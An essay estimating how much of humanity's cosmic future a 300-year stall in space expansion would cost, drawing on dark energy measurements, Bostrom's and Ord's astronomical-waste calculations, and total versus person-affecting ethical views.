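I think Bennett and colleagues are right that there is no general reason to delay computing, though waiting could still help once everything within reach is at the same temperature. The disagreement hardly matters for the reference stall, because both sides want a civilisation to take control of matter early, and a regime that keeps everyone in the Solar System saves none of the fuel outside it.

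## Would the loss change if dark energy is not constant?

If dark energy is weakening, as some recent measurements suggest, the reference stall probably puts fewer galaxies out of reach than it would in the standard model, and perhaps none. In some models the weakening makes the universe collapse, but not for about 20 billion years, so 300 years would still be a tiny part of the time left.

### How w determines what ships can reach

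Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number called w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. Pressure affects gravity as well as energy does, and a strongly negative pressure makes the expansion of space speed up. The value of w also fixes how the energy density changes as the scale factor a grows:

density ∝ a^(−3(1 + w)).

Ordinary matter has w = 0, so its density falls to an eighth when distances double. If dark energy has w = −1, as in the standard model, its density never changes. If w is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out slowly enough to keep the expansion accelerating in the long run, but at −1/3 or above it can't. If w is below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands.

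The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year for each year of waiting, whatever the value of w, so w affects the share of galaxies lost only by changing the radius. The table applies the earlier radius formula to Ord's values for today's universe and assumes that w stays constant forever.

| w | Long-run future | Radius within reach (billion light years) | Galaxies lost in 300 years (parts per 100 million) |
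|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | Big Rip in about 115 billion years | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| −1 | exponential expansion | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| −0.9 | slower acceleration | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| −0.5 | much slower acceleration | 67 | 1.3 |
| −1/3 or above | no lasting acceleration | no limit | 0 |

In a Big Rip, the scale factor becomes infinite at a finite date, and expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. If w is constant, the time left is roughly 11.5 billion years divided by how far w is below −1. For w = −1.1, that is 115 billion years, and a 300-year delay is about 3 billionths of it.

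At the other end of the table, light can pass any number of galaxies if it travels for long enough, so a late start puts none of them permanently out of reach. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before ships arrive and, in a large enough universe, an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others. If those neighbours expand at the same near-light speed, a 300-year delay moves the border 150 light years towards home. With a border 1 billion light years away on all sides, the loss is about 1 part in 2 million. That is more than the loss to expansion in the standard model, but it comes from having neighbours and would be the same if dark energy were constant.

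Even so, Ord thinks a civilisation in such a universe might be able to carry out a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson, which gets an infinite amount of computation from a finite store of energy by using the energy ever more slowly. A civilisation that managed this could start 300 years late and still have an infinite future.

### The evidence that dark energy is weakening

The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be one particular distance apart. Cosmologists use this distance as a ruler. They measure how large it looks at different redshifts to work out how fast space was expanding at different times. They usually combine the result with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the Big Bang) and Type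 Ia supernovae (exploding stars whose distances they can estimate from their brightness).

To test whether w changes, most analyses use the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w₀ is the value today and wₐ sets how much it has changed. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Cosmologists express the mismatch with these values in standard deviations, written σ. If dark energy really were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ mismatch about once in 370 tries and a 4.2σ mismatch about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery.

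DESI's first results came out in 2024, and *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) followed with measurements from three years of observations. The strength of the evidence that dark energy is not constant depends on which collection of supernovae is used. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for three collections and the effect of later corrections to the supernova data.

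| Supernovae added to DESI and the microwave background | 2024 | 2025 | After later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The three results now nearly agree, because the corrections weakened the strongest and strengthened the weakest. For the first two collections, researchers re-estimated the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies. For the third, they improved the calibration and the treatment of dust, and added newer microwave background data. Camilleri and colleagues then combined Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, for a total of 2,884, and found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy, or 3.1σ by another statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for having extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference.

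Without supernovae, DESI and the microwave background still give a 3.1σ signal, which *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) describes as the most robust result. DESI by itself gives only about 2σ, according to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025). In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the full six years of Dark Energy Survey data with DESI and the microwave background and found a 3.0σ departure from constant dark energy. Leaving out one kind of measurement at a time gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ.

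Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by DESI's result, but reports that the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident the team has misinterpreted it. In *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension*, Efstathiou (2026) calls the evidence for change "tentative". A persistent signal of about 3σ is worth taking seriously, but dark energy could still be constant.

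Cosmic expansion could still be accelerating even if dark energy is weakening. One fit to DESI and the microwave background suggests that acceleration has stopped, but *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) calls this inference fragile because that combination has no measurement close enough to the present. Most of the combinations tested in *Revisiting cosmic acceleration with DESI BAO* (2025) instead favour acceleration that has peaked and is slowly declining.

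### Different futures from similar data

All these measurements are of the past. To estimate how far ships could get, we have to choose a formula for dark energy and assume it holds for tens of billions of years. Formulas that fit the past about equally well can imply very different futures.

Camilleri and colleagues' best fit has w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. If we extend it forwards, acceleration ends in about 10 billion years, when the scale factor reaches 1.8. After that, w keeps rising without limit, dark energy fades to almost nothing and the gravity of matter slows the expansion. No galaxy would be permanently out of reach, so the stall would lose none. But cosmologists chose this formula because it is simple, and nobody has a physical reason to trust it that far ahead. *ΛCDM* (2025) points out that it would put us at a very special moment, shortly after dark energy appears and then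 disappears.

Tasinato (2026), in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, assumes that the ratio of dark energy to matter is settling towards a fixed value, and uses a formula with a milder future, w = w₀a⁻ⁿ. In this formula w approaches zero, so dark energy eventually thins out like matter. With Tasinato's illustrative values (n = ½, w₀ = −0.793 and matter making up 32% of today's energy), acceleration ends about 48 billion years from now. By then, light leaving today would have crossed about 19 billion comoving light years, already more than it could ever cross in the standard model, and that distance would keep growing without limit. Here too, the delay would put no galaxies out of reach. The same is true if the expansion of the universe eventually halts, a "Big Stall" that Wang (2025) predicts in *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI*. Wang puts his evidence at more than 5σ, far above what most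 other analyses find.

Abbott and colleagues found that w is above −1 today in every combination they tried, so a Big Rip looks less likely than it would if w were below −1. Their fits put w below −1 only in the past, and *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) shows that models in which w never goes below −1 are also compatible with the data. Dark energy would have to strengthen again for a Big Rip to happen. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists a Big Rip as one of three possible fates, along with endless expansion and collapse.

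### A universe that collapses

Dark energy could also fall below zero. It would then attract, helping matter to stop the expansion and pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) calculates when this would happen if dark energy has two parts, a negative constant and the energy of a very light hypothetical particle called an axion. Taking today's total energy density as 1, the paper's best fit has 0.28 in matter, 2.33 in the axion field and −1.61 in the constant. The positive parts shrink as space expands and the axion field changes. Once they add up to 1.61, the total is zero and expansion stops.

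In this model, the universe reaches its largest size in about 11 billion years, when cosmic distances are 1.69 times today's, and collapses about 20 billion years from now. If we use the fit's average values instead of its best ones, the collapse comes in about 26 billion years. Those averages are also consistent with a cosmological constant of zero, in which case the universe would expand forever.

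For the reference stall, 300 years is about 1.5 parts in 100 million of the 20 billion years left. The loss could be up to four times larger if what matters is how many galaxies people settle and how long they have them. Ships spreading at a steady speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so the running total of galaxies multiplied by years grows with the fourth power. Losing a small fraction of the time at the start then costs about four times that fraction of the total, or 6 parts in 100 million. (This ignores changes in the size of space, which are modest for most of the period.)

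A collapse would do far more damage to plans that depend on waiting. The background radiation would cool only from 2.7 to about 1.6 degrees above absolute zero before it warmed up again, so nobody could save energy for a much colder universe. Red dwarfs with trillions of years of fuel would never burn most of it. A civilisation in this universe would have good reason to hurry, but it would still lose almost nothing by starting 300 years late.

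Some of the support for a collapse depends heavily on assumptions. Gialamas and colleagues report a 93.8% preference for a future in which dark energy turns negative and may cause a collapse. That figure assumes that dark energy comes from a field with one particular kind of energy curve, and their main fits use the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae from before the recalibration that weakened the signal. In *Nonminimally Coupled Quintessence with Double Exponential Potential* (2025), linking the field directly to gravity replaces the future contraction with exponential expansion.

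### How near would the end have to be?

A 300-year stall would be 1% of the remaining time if the universe had 30,000 years left. If we also allow for the growth of settlements, the stall could reduce the total by 1% with roughly 100,000 years left, which is too little time for anyone to get much beyond the Milky Way. The collapse in Luu and colleagues' model is about 200,000 times further away than that.

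A Big Rip that close is ruled out if w is constant, since w would have to be below −100,000 and measurements put it near −1. A sudden collapse is harder to exclude. Luu and colleagues' axion field changes over billions of years, but a field balanced near the top of its energy curve can stay almost still for a long time and then fall quickly. In Gialamas and colleagues' best fit, a small displacement from the top grows by a factor of about 2.7 about every 270 million years. If such a fall ended the universe 100 million years from now, the reference stall would take up 3 millionths of the remaining time, and would reduce the total by about 12 millionths if settlement grows with the fourth power of time.

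To end everything within 100,000 years, the field would have to move thousands of times faster still. Any displacement from the top would have to grow by a factor of at least 2.7 every 100,000 years, yet the field must also have stayed near the top for about 10 billion years. That would require it to have started balanced to within 1 part in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰, and even the smallest quantum fluctuation would have upset that balance long ago.

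If the universe ended soon, the cause would therefore have to be something other than gradually changing dark energy. One candidate is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space with different physics forms at random and spreads at almost the speed of light, destroying whatever it reaches. Observers would get no useful warning. Measurements of cosmic expansion couldn't rule out vacuum decay, but they also give no reason to expect it within the next 100,000 years.

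## How can the same delay cost astronomical numbers of lives and almost none of the future?

By Bostrom's method, the reference stall loses about 3 × 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 1 part in 10 million of what humanity could achieve. The number of lives is huge because the stars could support an enormous number of people at once, and the fraction is tiny because they could go on doing so for billions of years.

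### Counting the lives

Bostrom counts only the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our Local Group. A larger region would give a larger number, but it would also be more likely to contain places that another civilisation had settled before us. The calculation has three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
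- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the number of human-like minds that the supercluster could run at once:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of these minds lives for about a century, a century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, and 300 years prevents 3 × 10³⁸. Bostrom gives the loss as about 10²⁹ lives per second, rounded up from 3 × 10²⁸. He allows almost no extra computing power for simulating the world these minds would live in, since he thinks a convincing environment would add little to what the minds themselves need.

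For people who doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom offers a version with biological humans, in which an average star supports 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay prevents more than 10¹³ lives. The reference stall prevents 3 × 10²³ lives.

*Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (Ćirković, 2002) had already given a much higher figure of about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the same paper, sets out the steps. The supercluster is at least 10¹² times as bright as the Sun. At the present temperature of the background radiation, a century of that light could power the processing of 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information. Ćirković assumes that a civilisation could use a tenth of this, and divides by 10²³ bits for each human being, a figure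 he takes from Freeman Dyson.

Bostrom set this estimate aside because he wanted a lower bound, and no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently. The estimate also divides by 10²³ bits, a number Dyson got from the heat a human body gives off in about one second, so the result is seconds of human experience, not whole lives. A century contains about 3 billion seconds, so Ćirković's figure falls to roughly 2 × 10³⁷ lives per century. That is a fifth of Bostrom's number, which is close for two such speculative calculations.

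### Dividing by the total

The share of the future lost is the number of lives lost divided by the number that would have been possible without the delay. A Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion years, or 100 million centuries. If the supercluster can support 10³⁸ lives in each century, it can support about 10⁴⁶ over that time. A 300-year delay loses 3 × 10³⁸ of them, or 3 parts in 100 million, which is the same as the share of its lifetime light that a Sun-like star gives off in 300 years.

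The supercluster is too close for any of its galaxies to move out of reach during the stall, so this figure includes only wasted starlight. The figure for the whole affectable universe also includes the galaxies that do move out of reach. Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at between 10²¹ and 10²³, and the table uses 10²².

| What we count | Lives lost in 300 years | Lives possible in total | Share lost |
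|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans, Virgo Supercluster | 3 × 10²³ | 10³¹ | 3 in 100 million |
| Simulated minds, Virgo Supercluster | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10⁴⁶ | 3 in 100 million |
| Simulated minds, affectable universe | 8.5 × 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵⁵ | 8.5 in 100 million |

The share in the last row is close to the 1 part in 10 million that comes from adding wasted starlight to lost galaxies. From the first row to the last, the number of lives lost grows by a factor of about 10²⁴, while the share lost less than triples. Better computers, or brains that need fewer operations, would raise the lives lost and the lives possible by the same factor. The share is therefore much more reliable than the number of lives lost, since it doesn't depend on guesses about nanotechnology or consciousness.

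Bostrom illustrates the size of the total in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. If one teardrop stood for all the happiness in one life, the tears of everyone who could live would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. The reference stall would take away only a ten-millionth of those tears, but the lost tears would still fill the oceans every second for ten thousand billion millennia.

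Ćirković concludes that excessive caution about settling space may deprive humanity of a "substantial fraction" of all the experience it could have had, and may already have done so. His own figures don't support this, but he never divides the energy lost by the total. He puts the mass of the supercluster's ordinary matter at 10¹⁵ Suns, and a century of light from 10¹² Suns carries away only about 7 parts in 10¹⁵ of the energy in that mass. Even if starlight were the only usable energy, a century's delay would waste only 1 or 2 parts in 100 million of it.

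A rough argument by Paul Christiano, repeated on the EA Forum wiki, reaches a similar estimate without counting stars. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy more than about 1 part in 10 billion of its value each year. If they worked much faster, little would be left by now. Over 300 years, that rate would mean a loss of 3 parts in 100 million. This is only a starting guess, but it makes the detailed results less surprising.

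### The price of delay in risk

Suppose a civilisation can set out now, or wait and be safer. As before, P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K the expected value of the future without one, and d the share lost by waiting. Leaving now is worth P × K. Waiting raises the chance of survival by some amount ΔP, so it is worth (P + ΔP) × K × (1 − d). Waiting is better if

ΔP > P × d ÷ (1 − d),

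which for a very small d is almost exactly P × d. K has dropped out, so the decision is the same whether the future could hold 10³¹ lives or 10⁵⁵. Since P can't be more than 1, a gain in safety larger than d is always enough to justify the wait.

Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue that reducing existential risk, rather than speeding up technology, should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though he calculates that 10²⁹ lives are lost for each second of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and he thought that people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

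Ord's figures imply a delay of about 50 million years for the same percentage point, which differs from Bostrom's figure because the two measure different losses. Bostrom compares the delay with the lifetime of a galaxy. 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, and he writes "over" 10 million, which allows for galaxies that last longer. Ord measures how much of the reachable volume is lost. The delay falls to about 30 million years if we count wasted starlight as well as lost galaxies, using the upper figure of 1 part in 10 million for every 300 years.

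| Basis for the exchange | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Risk worth a 300-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lifetime of galaxies | over 10 million years | under 0.00003 percentage points |
| Ord, reachable volume | about 50 million years | 0.000006 percentage points |
| Starlight and galaxies together | about 30 million years | 0.00001 percentage points |

At any of these rates, the reference stall removes less of the future than a 1 in 3 million increase in existential risk would. Nobody can estimate existential risk nearly that precisely. Published estimates for a single danger, such as stable totalitarianism, differ by whole percentage points.

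Ćirković points out that a civilisation that hasn't spread out is more exposed to disasters, so delay may also raise the risk of extinction. If staying in the Solar System added just a 1 in 3 billion chance of extinction per year, then over 300 years the added risk would, on average, lose as much of the future as the delay itself. The reference stall leaves this out because it holds the chance of survival fixed.

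Ord says people could make up for a one-year delay by, for example, using the year to achieve an improvement of 1 part in 5 billion in the speed of their spacecraft, in their chance of surviving until launch, or in what they achieve in each galaxy. In *The Precipice* he likewise says that the relative reduction in humanity's potential is what matters.

The example about speed is more generous than it needs to be. Because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, raising speed by a small fraction e raises volume by about 3e:

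(1 + e)³ ≈ 1 + 3e.

Ships need to be only 1 part in 15 billion faster to recover 1 part in 5 billion of the volume. Making up for the whole 300 years would take a gain of about 1 part in 50 million in speed, or 1 part in 17 million in safety or quality. These figures count only lost galaxies, and including starlight raises the required gains by up to about two-thirds. Three centuries of ordinary engineering would probably improve a spacecraft by far more than that, although engineers might not be working on spacecraft under a regime that bans interstellar travel.

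### Is the loss small just because the total is large?

Someone could object that measuring the loss as a fraction of the future hides a moral disaster. A hundred murders are no less terrible in a city of 10 million than in a village of 500. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and even by Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, the stall would lose 3 trillion times that many lives. If each of those lives would have been worth living, it is hard to see why their absence should matter less because many more lives exist elsewhere.

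The total view supports this objection. Bostrom's argument assumes that one person's welfare counts no less when many other people are also happy. For someone who accepts that, the stall is a loss of at least 3 × 10³⁸ good lives, and it would be a mistake to call it negligible without saying what it is being compared with. The absolute number also matters when the alternative doesn't grow with the size of the future. For example, K doesn't cancel in a choice between curing a disease today and launching the first ships a day earlier, because it appears on only one side of the comparison.

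But the same reasoning applies to every other way of affecting the long-term future. Anyone moved by the lives lost in the stall should be ten times as moved by a 1 in a million increase in the risk of extinction, because that means losing ten times as many expected lives. The absolute measure makes all of these stakes enormous without changing their order. It also implies that a one-minute delay loses more than 10³⁰ lives, so postponing a launch because of bad weather would be worse than any crime in history. Someone who accepts this still has to decide which losses to prevent first, which depends on their relative sizes.

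The comparison with atrocities is also weak because murder victims lose lives they already have, whereas the people missing because of the stall never exist. Bostrom recognises that most of them are not a loss on a person-affecting view. Dividing by the total does not settle whether they count as a loss, and anyone who rejects the total view has no reason to start from 3 × 10³⁸.

### If value has a ceiling

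So far, we have assumed that twice as many good lives are worth twice as much. Many people doubt that this holds for very large numbers. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Intuitively, this future seems to have a good part of the value of the best possible one. Few people would swap it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

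One way to capture this intuition is to put an upper limit on value:

V = f(total wellbeing),

where f always rises but flattens out as it approaches its ceiling. Common-sense utopia would then already be high on the curve. Biological humans around every star in the affectable universe would number 10³² at a time, or 10²¹ times as many people, but they would add comparatively little value.

Under a ceiling of this kind, the delay can't reduce value by a larger share than it reduces total wellbeing, as long as the curve of value against wellbeing starts at zero and gets steadily flatter. Forethought mentions the function tanh as an example of such a curve. If total wellbeing is three times the function's natural unit, value is already at 99.5% of its ceiling, and losing 1 part in 10 million of the wellbeing reduces value by only 3 parts in a billion. Farther along the curve, the loss shrinks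 toward zero.

Two of Forethought's objections to bounded value affect how much is lost to delay. One is that the value of our actions would depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If the universe already contains a lot of wellbeing, humanity's addition is small by comparison, and total value rises almost in proportion to what we add. The share of humanity's contribution lost to delay then goes back up to about 1 part in 10 million.

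The other objection is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even to people who don't think a utopia ten times as large is ten times as good. If goodness has a ceiling close to common-sense utopia and badness has no floor, then settling 10²² star systems adds little possible good and enormous possible harm. Forethought estimates that humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if there were more than about a 1 in 10²² chance that people would devote all those resources to suffering. In that case, a 300-year delay in expansion would be slightly beneficial. Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt the bounded view, which seems right, but people who hold that view can't assume the delay is a cost.

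Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) gives another argument for caring less. It returns to Dai's 2014 question of whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. People once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation. Suppose someone at that time was unsure which moral theory was right and let the theories bargain with one another. The total view would have traded most of its influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one, where far more was at stake. Our universe now seems small by comparison, so perhaps we should honour that deal and let other theories decide what we do here.

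Dai accepts that the argument may not persuade a total utilitarian. One reply is that nobody actually made the deal. Even if the argument works, it reduces the weight that the total view gives to everything in our universe, including extinction, by the same factor. Someone who accepted it would worry less about delay compared with present suffering, but would still trade 300 years of delay for a 1 in 10 million change in existential risk.

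### Whether the delay is an existential catastrophe

The galaxies and starlight lost during the delay cannot be recovered after the regime ends, so the loss meets the "permanent" part of Bostrom's condition of "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. Whether it is also drastic depends on how much potential must be lost to count as drastic. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises this question about Bostrom's definition, and Bostrom gives no threshold.

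None of the usual definitions of existential catastrophe would count the loss of a ten-millionth of the future. The EA Forum's entry on the term describes an event that "destroys humanity's long-term potential", and the delay leaves 99.99999% of that potential intact. Greaves distinguishes definitions based on lost potential from those based on lost expected value, but if we know that the regime will fall after 300 years, the loss is about equally small under both.

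Forethought has proposed a much lower bar for a wider category it calls "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 1 part in 1,000. The delay falls short of even this bar by a factor of 10,000. At the same rate of loss, expansion would have to start about 3 million years late to reach the bar.

"Drastic" cannot usefully refer to the absolute number of lives lost. By Bostrom's count, humanity has lost about 2 × 10³⁷ potential lives since he published his paper in 2003. If a loss of that size were enough, the mere passage of time since then would count as an existential catastrophe, and the term would not help identify the events most worth preventing.

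*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that indefinite technological stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, because it would forfeit value on a scale comparable to extinction. A permanent ban on leaving the Solar System would forfeit all but one of at least 10²¹ stars, while the same ban for 300 years would forfeit 1 part in 10 million. Nearly all of the harm such a ban could do to the long-term future therefore depends on whether somebody eventually lifts it.

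## Is delay larger than the other costs of a tyranny that ends?

If future settlers count as much as anyone else, the loss from the delay in the reference stall can be about ten trillion times as large as the harm from the suffering of the people who live through it. If only people who would exist anyway count, the suffering is usually the greater harm. For anyone who cares about the settlers, a tyranny can do more harm than either by permanently lowering the value of the later future. A reduction of 1 part in 10 million would equal the loss from the delay.

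### Delay as a shifted curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height v(t) is the value of everything happening to humanity at time t, measured per year. For a classical utilitarian, this is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The total value of the future is the area under the curve,

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from now until humanity's end.

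A delay shifts the curve to the right, the opposite of what early progress does, and leaves a gap at the start. Ord fills this gap with a flat line at today's level. For a tyranny that lasts D years, we can instead fill it with v_T, the yearly value of a world under the regime, which is negative if the misery outweighs the good.

The effect on the total depends on what happens at the far end. If humanity's end date is fixed, D years of tyranny go in at the start and D years drop off the end:

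change in V ≈ (v_T − v_end) × D.

Here v_end is the yearly value in the years lost at the end. If the end date also moves D years later, no years are lost, and the change is v_T × D.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares speeding up progress, when that also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album. The great songs come sooner, but the listener hears one fewer. A tyranny is like a bad track added at the start. If it delays humanity's end by as much as it delays progress, the only harm is the bad period itself, but if the end comes at a fixed time, humanity also loses the last part of its future.

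So when the end date moves, there is no cost of delay. Every year of free history still happens, only later, and the only loss is the harm the regime itself does. But if life under the regime were barely worth living on balance, v_T would be slightly positive, and the tyranny would have improved history by making it longer. Anyone who finds that absurd may be objecting to something the curve leaves out. Ord says the framework doesn't cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, and much of what people object to in tyrants is of that kind.

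### Which end date applies in space

Forethought lists the death of the Sun and asteroid impacts as endings whose dates are fixed. Other endings, such as decadence, nuclear war and using up resources too soon, would come later if civilisation developed later. Settlers in space would face both kinds. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a civilisation living on starlight loses 300 years of it if expansion is delayed by 300 years, but one living on stored matter can make the same store last just as long whenever it starts.

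For starlight, the right value for v_end is the height where the delayed and original curves meet, which is near the peak. An easy mistake is to use the height when the last stars go out, which is about zero because hardly anyone will be living on starlight by then, and conclude that the delay loses nothing. A late start doesn't postpone the fading of the stars, so the delayed curve runs 300 years behind while settlers spread, catches up once they have filled every star they are going to fill, and then declines on the original schedule. Ord models temporary advances in this way, and says that Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste was about an advance of this kind.

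Moving the curve sideways also assumes that late settlers find the same universe, when in fact some galaxies have gone out of reach. We have to add that loss separately, by making the shifted curve slightly lower:

v*(t) = (1 − ε) × v(t − D), once the tyranny is over.

In the standard model of cosmology, ε is 5.5 parts in 100 million for the reference stall. Only the late part of the curve drops, because settlers would have reached the missing galaxies last. This loss remains even if the end date moves. With a fixed end date and Sun-like stars, the wasted light adds another 3 parts in 100 million.

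### Settlers against victims

If the regime rules 10 billion people for 300 years, they live 3 × 10¹² person-years under tyranny. In Bostrom's more cautious estimate, 10²³ biological humans could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster at a time. Losing 300 years at that population means losing 3 × 10²⁵ person-years, which is ten trillion times the number lived under tyranny.

Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of stars. Bostrom gives each of the ten trillion stars 10 billion people, the same as the regime's population. The delay therefore prevents as many person-years of life at each star as people live under the regime in total. With only one star, the two costs would be equal if a year under tyranny is as bad as a settler's year is good.

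That proviso surely understates the harm the regime does, but a year of tyranny would have to be ten trillion times as bad as a settler's year is good for this alone to close the gap. Several changes together could also close it. If settlers fill only one star in a million, have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing even that, and a year under the regime is 10,000 times as bad as a settler's year is good, the harm equals the expected loss from the delay. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture will reject any such ratio and rank the harm first, however many stars settlers could fill.

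The comparison depends more on the assumption of a fixed end date than on any of these numbers. No galaxy in the supercluster moves out of reach during the stall, so if the end date moves later by the length of the stall, settlers confined to the supercluster lose nothing by starting late, and the harm to the tyranny's victims is the whole cost. But if there is a chance q that the end date is fixed, the expected loss from delay is q × 3 × 10²⁵ person-years. That is larger than the harm unless q is below 1 in 10 trillion, and nobody can be that sure about how civilisation ends.

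The total view's ratio of ten trillion to one also assumes that value grows in proportion to population. Ord's curve can represent theories in which extra people at a given time add less and less value. If every tenfold increase in population added the same amount of value, starting from one person, then 10²³ people would be worth only 2.3 times as much as 10 billion. A moderately cruel regime could then do more harm through its cruelty than through the delay.

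If digital minds can suffer, the regime could have far more victims. Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10²⁵ human-like minds. If that many suffered for 300 years, the total would be 3 × 10²⁷ person-years, a hundred times the person-years lost by delaying biological settlement. But if the settlers would also have been digital, their numbers rise by the same factor, and the loss from delay is again ten trillion times larger than the suffering.

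### If unborn settlers do not count

On a person-affecting view, the 3 × 10²⁵ lost person-years don't count in the comparison, because the settlers who would have lived them never exist. The people who set out after the tyranny aren't worse off either, because without it they would never have existed. Bostrom points out that any action with large effects on the future changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who will live.

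The same argument excludes most of the victims from the count, because nearly all the regime's subjects are born after it takes power and most of them would not have existed without it. If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive at the start, with an average of 40 years left, the harm covers about 3 × 10¹¹ person-years, a tenth of the earlier figure.

It is hard to believe that the regime does no wrong to its later subjects. One reply is that once they exist, they have an interest in being free, so an earlier collapse at any point in the reign would help the people then alive. Another is that creating a life full of suffering is bad even if creating a happy one isn't good. Whichever reply we accept, the harm to victims is large and the settlers who never exist lose nothing, so the harm to victims outweighs the delay, reversing the total view's ranking.

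The reversal depends on the assumption that nobody now alive could live long enough to take part in the expansion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in medicine or technology below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. People who did survive might use the resources of space to extend their lives and enlarge their minds, perhaps gaining billions of years of experience. If such gains don't diminish much as they grow, even a 1% chance of them is worth a great deal. A person-affecting utilitarian would then care a lot about speed, because anyone who died before the expansion began would miss these gains.

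More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through a related question with numbers. The paper is about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and considers only the interests of people alive today. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years. If launching now has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

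(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. When safety research lowers the risk over time, some waiting makes sense, but usually only months or a few years. In the simplest version of the model, waiting 300 years is best only if the risk starts close to certainty and falls by less than 0.01% a year.

We can use the same death rates to estimate what a person alive at the start of the reference stall would lose. Someone with an average of L years left and a constant risk of death has an e^(−300/L) chance of outliving the regime. The last column of the table shows the expected loss of life in freedom, assuming survivors get long lives once the regime falls. The billion-year figure only illustrates what might be possible if people could keep backup copies of their minds.

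| Medicine under the regime | Average years left | Chance of outliving it | Free life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than today's | 40 | 0.06% | 99.94% |
| A cure for ageing | 1,400 | 81% | 19% |
| Minds with backup copies | 1 billion | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |

The first row is too optimistic because people age, and none would live 300 years. The delay deprives them of everything a longer life would have offered. If each of 8 billion people loses 1,360 years, the total is about 1.1 × 10¹³ person-years, over three times the 3 × 10¹² that people spend under the regime. Delay can therefore be the largest loss even on a person-affecting view.

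These people die from a lack of medicine, though, which is a separate problem from a lack of ships. The reference stall only stops expansion. A regime could ban interstellar travel and still cure ageing, if only because the ruler wanted the treatment. Most of its subjects might then live to see the launch, unless the regime killed them. And someone with 1,400 years to live, as measured on Earth, can't travel much more than 1,400 light years from home, so the fate of distant galaxies would make little difference to them. The delay in expansion itself would greatly harm the living only if they could live for millions of years or more and the regime kept them from doing so.

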